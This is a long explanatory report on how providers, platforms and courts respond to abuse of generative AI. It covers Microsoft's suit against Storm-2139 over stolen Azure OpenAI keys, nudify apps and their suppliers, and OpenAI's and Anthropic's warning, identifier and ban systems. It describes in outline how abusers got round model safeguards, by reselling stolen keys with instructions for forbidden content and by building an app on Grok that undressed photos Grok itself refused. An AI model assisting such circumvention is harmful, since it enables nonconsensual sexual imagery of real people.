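Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group resold this access with instructions for making forbidden content. In effect, it sold a wrapper app that ran on other people's API keys. Its customers produced thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

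According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company found in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content, and then established that the keys were stolen. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

These companies were victims too. When a key is stolen, the provider's records lead to a paying customer who knows nothing about the app, and suspending that account cuts off an innocent business's access to the service. The responsibility clauses in contracts like OpenAI's and Anthropic's could also leave the customer disputing charges for the thief's requests. Microsoft counted the value of the stolen service among its own losses, but it is unclear from the complaint whether any customer had paid for it.

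A thief can also use a stolen key for some time before being stopped. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole an AI API key from one of their targets and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. An investigator with only the provider's logs might at first have suspected the key's owner.

### How to sue someone whose name you don't know

American courts let a plaintiff sue an unknown person under a placeholder name, usually "John Doe", and substitute the real name later. Microsoft's case went roughly as follows.

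1. **Filing.** The plaintiff describes what each Doe did and gives whatever is known, such as an online alias. Microsoft sued ten Does in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024. None of them was known to live there. Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction because the group's web addresses depended on registries based in Reston, Virginia, and its images passed through a computer in the state.

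2. **Emergency orders.** A judge can act before the defendants learn of the case, so that they have no time to destroy evidence. Judge Michael Nachmanoff authorised Microsoft to seize a website that it considered essential to the scheme. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, as recorded in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a docket page.

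3. **Getting records.** Normally the two sides must confer before either can demand evidence, which is impossible when one side is unknown. The plaintiff therefore asks the judge for permission to send early subpoenas, which are legal demands for records, to companies that dealt with the Does. A web host might supply an email address and the network address of a login. A further subpoena to the email service or internet provider might turn those into a name.

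4. **Naming the defendants.** On 27 February 2025, ten weeks after filing, Microsoft asked to replace some of the Does with four named people, who it said appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the one in Illinois in a way that allows it to sue again.

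5. **Judgment.** The plaintiff must notify the defendants, and a judge may allow this by email or public notice if nothing else is likely to work. For a later suit against five Does, Microsoft (2026) put the complaint and a summons for each of them on a public web page. A defendant who has been served in the US normally has 21 days to respond. If nobody does, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which it can win without a trial.

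Microsoft credits the names to "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the legal term for step three) and does not list the records it obtained. The group itself provided some help. Once the filings were public, people on its channels speculated about who the Does were, and one post discussed the real name of someone Microsoft later sued. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else. Others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs.

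A plaintiff can win a Doe suit without identifying the defendants. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), filed in 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction. In a separate case, *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York also entered judgment against two defendants still named only as John Does, but granted only part of Microsoft's request. Such an injunction can still be useful because other companies will act on it. When Microsoft sued four Does over the abuse of its software-signing service, the court ordered a domain registrar to block access to a web address, according to *Computer Crime* on the legal blog Internet Cases.

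The Storm-2139 case has produced less than that, at least in public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, credits the suit with seizing the group's domains and cutting off its revenue, but mentions no judgment, arrest or payment. The omission is probably significant, because the list reports such results for other cases, including prison sentences in Egypt for one group that sold phishing kits and arrests in Nigeria linked to another. Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the US and abroad in February 2025, so an investigation may still be under way without publicity.

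### Why one harmed user would struggle to do the same

Individuals can file John Doe suits too. A man who spent $300 on one of the fake dating apps could file one for fraud. He would have the app's name and a card statement, and he could ask a judge to let him subpoena Apple or Google for the publisher's details.

But Microsoft started with much more. The abuse had gone through its own computers, and it investigated for almost five months before filing. It could sue for unauthorised access to those computers, infringement of its copyrights and trademarks, racketeering, and interference with its customer contracts. A person who appeared in one of the images might not even know that the image existed. She also could not use Microsoft's claims, which protect its property and business, and would need her own, such as invasion of privacy.

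Cost is probably the greater obstacle. Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation. To sue under the main US computer-crime statute, Microsoft had to show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of the investigation alone was enough to meet that test. A scam victim who spent as much to find the scammer would usually spend more than he had lost. Users of the dating apps could in theory split the expense in a class action, but lawyers who work for a share of the damages avoid defendants who are unlikely to pay any.

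The two kinds of plaintiff also want different things. Microsoft wanted the service to stop, and seizing a website helped even though nobody had paid Microsoft anything. A scam victim wants his money back, and to get it through a lawsuit he needs a named defendant with assets, in a country whose courts will enforce the judgment. For an Indonesian who has sent money to a gang in Cambodia, a lawsuit in Virginia against an unknown person is not realistic. The payment is a better lead than the chatbot. Klub Romantis collected by bank transfer and digital wallet, so a bank or wallet company had a record of where the money went. If the victim reports the payment quickly enough, the bank may be able to freeze the money. If he paid by card, he can ask the card company to reverse the charge.

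Even when an account can be traced to a named person, that person may not be the operator. In the Cambodian network that WhatsApp helped to expose, OpenAI found records of employees' debts and fines, and conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish each worker's circumstances, but some of the people typing the messages may have been trafficked. A plaintiff relying on the account details might sue one of them instead of the employer.

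### Does "disrupted" mean stopped?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all say they "disrupted" these operations. In the weapons section of its 2026 report, Anthropic uses the word to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". Elsewhere in the report it uses the word more loosely. It lists as disrupted the Malian surveillance platform, which is still in use, and the reseller for life scientists, who was back within days. Without separate evidence, readers can take the word to mean only that the provider closed the accounts it knew about.

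Anthropic's best evidence on the dating apps is a list of brand names, web addresses and app identifiers, which outsiders can use to look for the apps. OpenAI published the names that the Klub Romantis scammers used and some of their images. The companies' figures are harder to check. Anthropic counted personas and users from activity it could observe, and only outlined its method. OpenAI acknowledges that its main source is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. These messages suggested that the scammers had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Neither company has published a follow-up showing that the scam stopped.

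Microsoft's evidence is stronger because the company had to persuade a judge, and anyone can read the complaint. The arguments among the group's members suggest that the seizure hurt the group. Still, Microsoft alleges that one defendant had what appear to be stolen Google keys, and that two others had tools for reaching several other companies' models. Taking down one website would not have cut off that access. Microsoft wrote at the time that "no disruption is complete in one day".

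None of the three companies reports having contacted a victim. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names out of its filings to protect them, and has not said whether it told them privately. The dating app users could learn the truth only by finding a brand name they recognized in a long report about cybercrime. Anthropic may not have known who these users were, but the studio's servers would have held their accounts, and Apple and Google would have had billing details for anyone who paid through the app stores.

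The Klub Romantis scammers had ChatGPT produce status reports that gave each victim's identity, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take in the final demand, which they called the "kill". OpenAI published an excerpt with the names blacked out. That was right for a public document, but Indonesian police or banks could have used the unredacted report to warn people who were about to lose money. OpenAI has not said whether it gave them the report. In the later case that began with WhatsApp's tip, OpenAI did share "relevant indicators" with authorities, which may or may not have included victims' names.

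A good argument against having AI companies write to victims directly is that an unexpected email telling a man that his girlfriend was a chatbot and that he had been robbed would look much like the start of a recovery scam. OpenAI's February 2026 report also covers one of these, in which a gang posed as law firms and the FBI and offered to recover money for people who had already been cheated. The man would have more reason to believe his own bank or the app store that had taken his payment, and either might be able to return some of the money. But they can only warn the people they know about, and OpenAI had the list of names for Klub Romantis.

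## Nudify apps: removal and return

A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or pornographic image, usually without that person's knowledge. Most of the targets are women and girls. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) describes a California middle school where fake nudes of 16 eighth-graders circulated in February 2024, and cites an FBI warning about extortionists who make such images from strangers' social media pictures. Nudify apps are the best-documented group of AI apps that disappear and return, because researchers and reporters have counted them since 2023, traced their suppliers and checked what was left after each round of removals.

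### How many there are

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) has the largest count of websites. Using ordinary search engines in March 2026, the institute found 181 sites that turn uploaded pictures of real people into sexual images. Together the sites drew about 40 million unique visitors a month, though anyone who used two of them was probably counted twice. In 2023 the network analysis firm Graphika counted 34 providers with 24 million visitors in a month. The market has probably grown, but the two counts are not fully comparable because the institute also included face-swap and image-editing tools that lacked safeguards.

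Phone apps are easier to follow because each has a store listing. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's stores for words such as "nudify" and tested dozens of apps, some from a list CNBC supplied. The testers used only the apps' free features, with AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. The group's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 64 offending apps, 38 of them in both stores. Together the apps had drawn 705 million downloads and earned $117 million. Many were general photo and video editors, however, so an unknown share of those downloads had nothing to do with nudity.

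*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published that April by the Tech Transparency Project, tested the top ten results from seven searches run in each store with new accounts. The stores were selling ads for some of these apps and suggesting search terms that led to more of them.

| 2026 | Who looked | What they found | What the stores then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 55 apps on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store | Google 31, Apple 27 or 28 |
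| March | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | "Numerous" apps in both stores | Not stated |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 20 of 49 apps on Google Play, 18 of 46 in Apple's store | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| June | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Nothing under the search terms used in March | |

Some removed apps returned to the stores. Apple restored two of the apps it had removed in January, according to The Verge (Bonifield, 2026). An app called Sintry disappeared from Google Play and returned rated "mature" instead of 12 and up. Returning is easier outside the stores. Website operators register new domain names when Meta blocks the old ones, and some Telegram bots include instructions for finding a replacement if Telegram removes them.

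### The models behind them

A model provider can act against a nudify app only if the app uses the provider's API, and most nudify websites probably don't. Both the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the San Francisco City Attorney describe the typical site as built on an open-weight image model, which anyone can download. The institute names Stable Diffusion and Flux as examples. Neither source lists the model behind each site, so a particular site may still use a provider's API.

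Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model on their own computer or a rented one. An operator who does this needs no account or API key from the model's developer, so the developer has nothing to suspend. The pictures never reach the developer's computers either, so its classifiers cannot detect them and it has no log to search later. Such a site isn't strictly a wrapper app, although it looks the same to its users.

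The developer's licence may forbid sexual images of real people, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the operator and sue. Nor can the developer add safeguards to copies already in circulation. According to the San Francisco complaint, people keep sharing older releases even after developers add safeguards to new ones, and they also share versions that others have trained to produce pornography. Such training takes little effort. With a technique called low-rank adaptation, a user can train a model to reproduce a particular person from a handful of photographs. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable adaptations of this kind that depict real people. Some users of the message board 4chan run the whole process on their own computers, so they need no website, payment company or app store.

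The phone apps are harder to classify, but at least one ran on a commercial API. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, the app displayed a notice that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, might process uploaded pictures. It then undressed the woman in the test photograph. Its developer in Tokyo confirmed that he used Grok and said he'd had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened moderation, renamed the app and kept using Grok.

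xAI had already dealt with this problem in its own products. In January 2026, after users of the social network X had publicly asked Grok to undress women in huge numbers, xAI added safeguards, and by March Grok appeared to have stopped complying. The Tech Transparency Project found that the Grok phone app also refused. So in the spring of 2026 xAI's own app blocked a request that a customer's app, running on xAI's technology, carried out. xAI could have closed that gap, because the customer's requests passed through its computers. It did not respond to questions about the app.

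The model behind most of the other phone apps is unknown, because the testers recorded what the apps produced and few developers said what they had built on. One developer, Collart, said it screened users' requests with OpenAI's moderation tool, but that tool checks content and does not make the videos. Even if a commercial provider is involved, suspension has a limited effect, because a deployer can change supplier, as FoloToy could, and for these apps the replacement may be a model that is free to download.

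### App stores

Apple and Google take up to 30% of an app's earnings and pay the rest to its publisher, so they should know where the money goes. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires Apple to verify and display a trader's address, phone number and email. These details are not always useful. The Tech Transparency Project's emails to two developers bounced, and the address listed for an app called Florie was a parcel shop in Denmark.

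Some developers changed their apps after the tests. Bizo Mobile, a Polish developer whose dress-up game could produce nudes, released a stricter Android version on 23 January, four days before the Tech Transparency Project published its report. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, which had made nude images in January, no longer did so when the testers tried them again, though they would still put a woman in a bikini.

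The empty searches of June 2026 are also an improvement, but they show only that the stores had dealt with apps that advertised themselves as nudifiers. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. A search for "undress" would miss an app marketed as a way to make friends laugh.

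### Advertising and the CrushAI lawsuit

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, a Hong Kong company that it says runs a group of apps called CrushAI. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) explains that the company kept buying ads on Facebook and Instagram after Meta repeatedly removed them. The complaint alleges more than 87,000 ads from at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, according to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*. Meta asked for an order against further advertising and for $289,200, mostly to cover its own costs. Even if Meta won everything it asked for, CrushAI could still operate elsewhere and the women in the pictures would receive no money.

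Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) shows how much public records can reveal about who is behind an app. Nearly all the CrushAI sites hid their owner, but one was openly registered to Joy Timeline. Through old app-store listings for Crushmate, one of the CrushAI apps, Bellingcat's reporters found a second Hong Kong company, Soul friendship. They got its contact details by switching Apple's store page to the Dutch version. The same two people owned both companies, each holding 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. A third company, in Wuhan, had registered Crushmate as a US trademark. To prove that the name was in use, it had submitted a screenshot of what looked like the app's account with Stripe, a payment company. The screenshot showed 4,563 payments, worth about $45,600 if each was for the $9.99 weekly subscription.

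Tracing the companies did not turn up anyone willing to take responsibility for the app. Each Hong Kong company had share capital of HK$100 (about $13), which doesn't measure what it earned but gives no assurance that it could pay damages. When Bellingcat wrote to a support address, someone replied that the app had closed and "the team no longer exists". By that person's account, this happened months before Meta sued, so the lawsuit probably did not cause the closure. Joy Timeline was still buying domain names in May 2025.

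Other nudifiers kept advertising on Meta's platforms despite the lawsuit and Meta's new detection technology. Indicator found at least 9,156 more advertisements there in the autumn of 2025, and a later audit found 11,336 that had appeared since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the advertisements found in the later audit, but by then they had reached millions of users. More than half of the 11,336 (5,909) promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics, but that doesn't explain why it accepted these advertisements.

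An agency can also stand between Meta and the advertiser. EU law requires Meta to disclose who paid for an advertisement. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* used these disclosures to connect more than 7,600 advertisements for nudify-capable apps with GatherOne, one of the Chinese agencies that Meta authorises to place advertisements for Chinese clients. The Facebook pages appeared to belong to invented people. As with an API gateway, Meta sees the agency's name and only the agency knows the client. After the report came out in July 2026, GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and "girlfriend" services. Meta banned one of the apps, BAfter, which left Google Play that month after about 19 months.

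Advertising may matter less to established sites than these numbers suggest. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites came from display advertisements and 3.6% from social media, while more than half of visitors went directly to the site's address. Some of those visitors may have first learned of the site from an advertisement, but people who already know the address will keep visiting after the advertisements stop.

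### Payment

A payment company has to know where to send a merchant's money, and its records can also identify buyers. The Stripe screenshot, for example, included customers' partly hidden email addresses. Payment records are therefore some of the best evidence of who ran an app and who used it, if the operator deals with the payment company directly.

Many operators avoid taking payments directly. The institute detected the names or code of Square, Stripe and PayPal, each on between 20 and 39 of the 181 sites, without confirming that any of them processed payments there. When it examined 28 sites more closely, it found card payments routed through cryptocurrency intermediaries behind a familiar-looking checkout page. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's store and spend inside Telegram. One large site recruited "dealers" to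 collect customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. An investigator who traced such a payment would reach the dealer before the site's operator.

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reports that ClothOff, a well-known nudify service, disguised its sales as purchases of downloadable gaming content on the marketplace G2A. G2A suspended the sellers and reported them to the authorities. ClothOff survived the loss of this payment channel, and Indicator was still writing about it in late 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* notes that state attorneys general have since asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop processing payments for such services.

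### Hosting, domain names and sign-in

A nudify site also needs a domain name, a server and often a login system, and a few large companies supply most of these. In July 2025 Lakatos and Mantzarlis inspected the code of 85 sites for Indicator. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users log in with a Google account. In the institute's larger sample of 181 sites, 104 used Cloudflare and 65 had registered their domains with Namecheap. The institute stresses that these companies may not have known what they were supporting.

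Suppliers vary in how much they know about the operator. The owners of 144 of the 181 sites had hidden their details from the public register of domain names, though the registrar would still have account and payment records. The institute found 14 companies behind the sites, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. It also found signs that many sites shared an owner, such as the same server address, support email or browser-tab icon. These signs help with enforcement because a supplier may be able to use them to link a closed site to its replacement. But the operators use standard web software that lets them change hosts quickly, so one company's refusal to serve them may do little to stop them.

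Google and other sign-in companies have an account for the developer who installed the login button and one for each person who used it. A prosecutor trying to find out who used a nudify site on a schoolgirl's photograph might learn more from those records than from the site's own. Six of the ten leading sites that Indicator examined in late 2025 still offered Google login.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

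David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the owners of 16 of the most popular sites in August 2024. California law lets him bring such a case on behalf of the public, so he didn't need a victim as plaintiff. Victims seldom know whom to sue. His chief deputy, Yvonne Meré, told reporters that the images carry no marks that lead back to a website (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). A girl might learn which classmate shared a picture of her and still not know which site made it, so she couldn't sue the site's operator even if it were a properly registered company.

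Chiu sued several unknown owners as Does, as Microsoft had done. By March 2025 his office had identified previously unknown owners. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), some registrars, and the registries that run domains such as .com, had helped take sites down, and ten sites were offline or unavailable in California by June. One owner, Briver LLC of New Mexico, agreed to pay the city a $100,000 penalty and accept a permanent ban on running such sites.

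By February 2026 the total had risen to 11 sites, Chiu said in an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). He said his office had served eight defendants, settled with two of them and expected default judgments against at least three more. It was still trying to serve another. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had told Fortune (2024) that the city faced an uphill battle, but that winning by default could still produce orders to registrars, web hosts and payment companies that would shut down a site whose owner never appeared in court.

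Closing 11 popular sites was a substantial result for one city's lawyers, but it took 18 months. Chiu said the sites were shut "at least in California", since an operator can block one state and still serve users elsewhere. Demand also seems to have moved to other sites. In October 2025, the ten leading sites Indicator tracked had 4% more visits than six months earlier.

### Laws against the tools and their suppliers

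The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It targets the images more than the apps that make them. Britain has gone further by making it an offence, since February 2026, to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one. Its Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also makes it a crime to supply a nudification tool.

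California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, allows victims to sue third parties that knowingly help to create or distribute deepfake pornography, and lets public prosecutors seek civil penalties. If a company such as a web host receives evidence that its service keeps a deepfake pornography site running, it has 30 days to stop providing that service. After that, the law presumes that the company is knowingly helping.

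On 17 July 2026, Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters demanding that they remove 13 nudify apps or face civil penalties, according to ThreatCluster's *San Francisco Demands Action Against AI Nudify Apps from Apple and Google*. His office estimated that the two companies had probably made millions in fees from such apps, according to Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026). Reports from a watchdog group had already led to the removal of dozens of apps.

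The European Union banned the tools themselves. In July 2026 The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that the ban would start on 2 December and also cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* confirmed in December that it had taken effect. The ban amends the EU's AI Act, which sets its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for prohibited practices. The Act exempts some free and open-source AI systems, but not those used for prohibited practices, so an operator cannot escape the ban by using a downloaded model. The EU still has to find the operator, and a fine based on turnover has little effect on a company that has dissolved. The AI Act has no equivalent of California's 30-day rule, but under the Digital Services Act a hosting company can lose its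 protection from liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content up.

### Should suppliers be liable after notice?

The best reason to hold suppliers responsible is that they can be found. Cloudflare, Apple and Stripe have known addresses, lawyers and money, while a nudify operator may hide its domain registration and give a parcel shop as its address. Holding suppliers responsible only after they have been notified answers the fairest objection, that a company with millions of customers cannot know what each of them does. Many of these sites use open-weight models, so no model provider can cut them off, and the other suppliers are often the only companies that can interrupt them.

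A supplier threatened with penalties may drop a customer first and investigate later, if at all, because one small customer is worth less to a web host than a lawyer's opinion costs. A competitor or a malicious former partner could send a false notice, and a lawful business could lose its website for weeks while it disputed the notice. Legal experts have also warned that San Francisco's litigation may invite First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). One defendant, Richard Tang, argued that his Deepnude tool was protected speech, as Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* records, but he later settled.

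Ordinary image editors are a harder problem. The Tech Transparency Project treated bikini pictures as an apparent breach of Google's rules against degrading people. Kindroid, a companion app that produced such a picture, replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". Both positions are reasonable. A picture of a colleague in a bikini can be harassment, but a clothing shop may want to show customers how its swimwear would look on them. A web host cannot easily tell these uses apart, and it cannot tell whether the person in a picture agreed to it.

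The worst sites are easy to identify. One of Briver's invited users to "See Anybody Nude for FREE". A supplier can easily check a notice that quotes such a claim and includes a test result, and 30 days is ample time. Liability after notice seems well justified for such sites, particularly when the notice comes from a public prosecutor who can be held to account for mistakes. For a general editor with a weak filter, a warning and a second test would do less damage, and the changes at Bizo Mobile and Collart suggest that this approach can work.

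Victims might gain a defendant who can pay, but under AB 621 they would still have to connect the picture to a particular app. The uploads on the operator's server and the payment and login records could establish that connection, but some of them may disappear when a supplier closes the account. A supplier that receives a notice should save the records it holds before it cuts the site off.

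## Warnings, bans and user identifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic can warn or ban deployers who hold accounts with them, but they can't cut off a nudify site that runs on a downloaded model. OpenAI has published the steps it follows before it cuts off a deployer, and Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. Both companies also let deployers mark which end user a request comes from, so that one person's abuse doesn't have to get the whole app cut off.

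### OpenAI's warning procedure

OpenAI added automated checks when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Its developer documentation describes what happens to an "organization", the company's term for the customer account that a deployer's API keys belong to.

1. Classifiers sort each request by risk.
2. If the organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
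3. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI doesn't say how many times counts as "repeatedly", so a deployer can't tell how close it is to a warning. OpenAI currently lists suspicious biology and chemistry as grounds for blocking an end user, and it runs separate checks for hacking. These criteria don't cover a teddy bear that discusses sex or a chatbot that feigns love, so OpenAI would have to catch those by other means.

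A week's grace gives an honest developer time to find the culprit. It is less effective against an app whose owner plans to close it within days, though OpenAI can suspend a customer sooner under its contract.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a faster procedure for suspected hacking. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models concerned while it reviews the activity. The suspension apparently lasts seven days, since OpenAI tells customers who want access back "before the 7-day period ends" to contact support. OpenAI acknowledges that it may flag legitimate security work while it calibrates the system. For customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI doesn't store after replying, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

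### Safety identifiers

A safety identifier is a code that a deployer attaches to each request to show which end user sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to make the code by hashing a username or email address. Hashing the same address always produces the same code, which is very hard to reverse. OpenAI can therefore see that several requests came from one person without learning the person's name.

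Hashing an email address only partly hides it, because anyone who has a suspect's address and knows the deployer's method can compute the hash and look for a match. This weakens privacy, but it could help an investigator after an app has closed and its list of users is gone. If the deployer hashed an internal user number instead, the hash is of little use without the deployer's database.

User identifiers give OpenAI milder options than cutting off the whole app. It may delay an answer to a suspicious user while it runs extra checks. If it has high confidence that a user broke the rules, it can block that identifier without affecting other users. A mistaken block is hard to correct, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

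OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. Honest deployers have a good reason to use them, since they protect the deployer's account, but a dishonest deployer can leave them out or invent a new code for every request. Identifiers also help little when the deployer causes the harm. In the fake dating apps, blocking an end user's identifier would have cut off a victim without stopping the fraud.

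### One abusive user among 5,000

Suppose a chemistry tutoring app has 5,000 users and sends all their questions to OpenAI under one API key. One user repeatedly asks how to make a nerve agent.

Without identifiers, OpenAI sees one customer whose traffic includes some alarming requests. It returns errors and emails the deployer, but it can't tell her which user to look for. If she keeps conversations by account, she can probably find him and close his account the same day. If she keeps no records, or the warning goes to an address she never reads, the requests may continue past the deadline. OpenAI then stops the app's access to the model, and the tutor stops working for the 4,999 other users too.

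If an app with 5,000 users sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI can link abusive requests to one identifier and block it. The abusive user gets an error, the other 4,999 are unaffected, and the deployer knows which account to examine. OpenAI says that in hacking cases it suspends a single user only after human review and warnings.

If the app accepts any email address, a blocked user can sign up again in a minute and get a new code. OpenAI tells deployers to prevent this, and the deployer's whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI suggests requiring people to log in, and says that asking for a credit card or an ID card "reduces risk further". If visitors can try the app without logging in, the deployer can send a code for the session instead, but a blocked visitor may be able to get back in by starting another session.

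If OpenAI mistakenly blocks a toxicology student, the deployer could restore her access by giving her a new code, but that would look the same as helping an abuser get around a block. An honest deployer would do better to contact OpenAI first.

### Anthropic's user profiles

Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a fuller record, a profile of someone a platform serves through the API. The platform creates the profile and can attach its number to each request. The first beta version is dated March 2026.

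There are two kinds of profile. An "application" profile represents an individual end user of a product built on Claude, such as a student using the tutoring app. A "passthrough" profile represents a company to which the platform resells access to Claude. If a reseller kept accurate passthrough profiles, Anthropic could tell the reseller's clients apart and act against one of them.

Anthropic's *List User Profiles* includes fields for the real name of the person or company, the country, the type of entity, the account's status, the date it was opened, the platform's own reference number, and hashed versions of the name and email address. Each field stays empty unless the platform chooses to fill it in, and Anthropic doesn't verify the details. New profiles are "application" by default, so a careless reseller could record a client company as if it were one person using an app.

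Anthropic gives platforms a reason to use profiles, because it can grant a profile special permission, such as the "cyber" grant in its documentation. The platform sends the user or company an enrolment link. A security firm that wants the permission will probably cooperate, but the unauthorised resellers who supplied the dating studio had a strong reason not to give Anthropic a list of their clients.

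A gateway also has to pass the information on. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how Vercel, which offers developers one connection to many models, does this. A developer gives Vercel a code for each end user, and Vercel forwards it in the field each provider uses. OpenAI and Meta receive it as a safety identifier, and Anthropic receives it as a user ID in the request's metadata. If the request fails and Vercel redirects it to another company's model, Vercel forwards the code too.

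Vercel limits the code to 64 characters and tells developers to leave out personal information. The gateway therefore helps a provider recognise a repeat offender but not identify that person. If a developer never sets a code, Vercel has none to forward.

### Identity checks on account holders

To find the deployer, a provider must rely on what it knows about the account holder. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for government ID and, in some cases, a selfie. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic has also strengthened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which it described as common routes for creating fraudulent accounts.

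Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's policy has also tied access to where customers are and who owns them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). People and businesses in unsupported regions such as China are ineligible, as are overseas companies controlled from those regions. Using Claude from an unsupported region can lead to an identity check.

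According to its documentation, OpenAI reviews applicants for its cybersecurity models and approves a specific person or organisation. Applicants must do more than verify their identity to get access to the most specialised of these models. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published checks cover every new API account.

Requiring identity documents would make it harder to open an account under a false name, as the operators of romance scams do. But the documents only identify the person who opened the account, who may be a hired stand-in. They can't identify a thief who uses somebody else's API key, as Storm-2139 allegedly did.

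The checks have also led to bans for people who say they did nothing wrong. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from users who had lost their accounts after submitting Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Some people with Chinese passports also reported closures, while others could still use Claude. If Anthropic was judging residence by passport, it was using poor evidence, since many people live outside the country that issued theirs.

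### Anthropic's ban figures

The earliest total covers the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the latest runs to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
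| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either increase.

Growth is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about eight times its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). But existing customers may have spent more, so the number of accounts may have grown much less than revenue.

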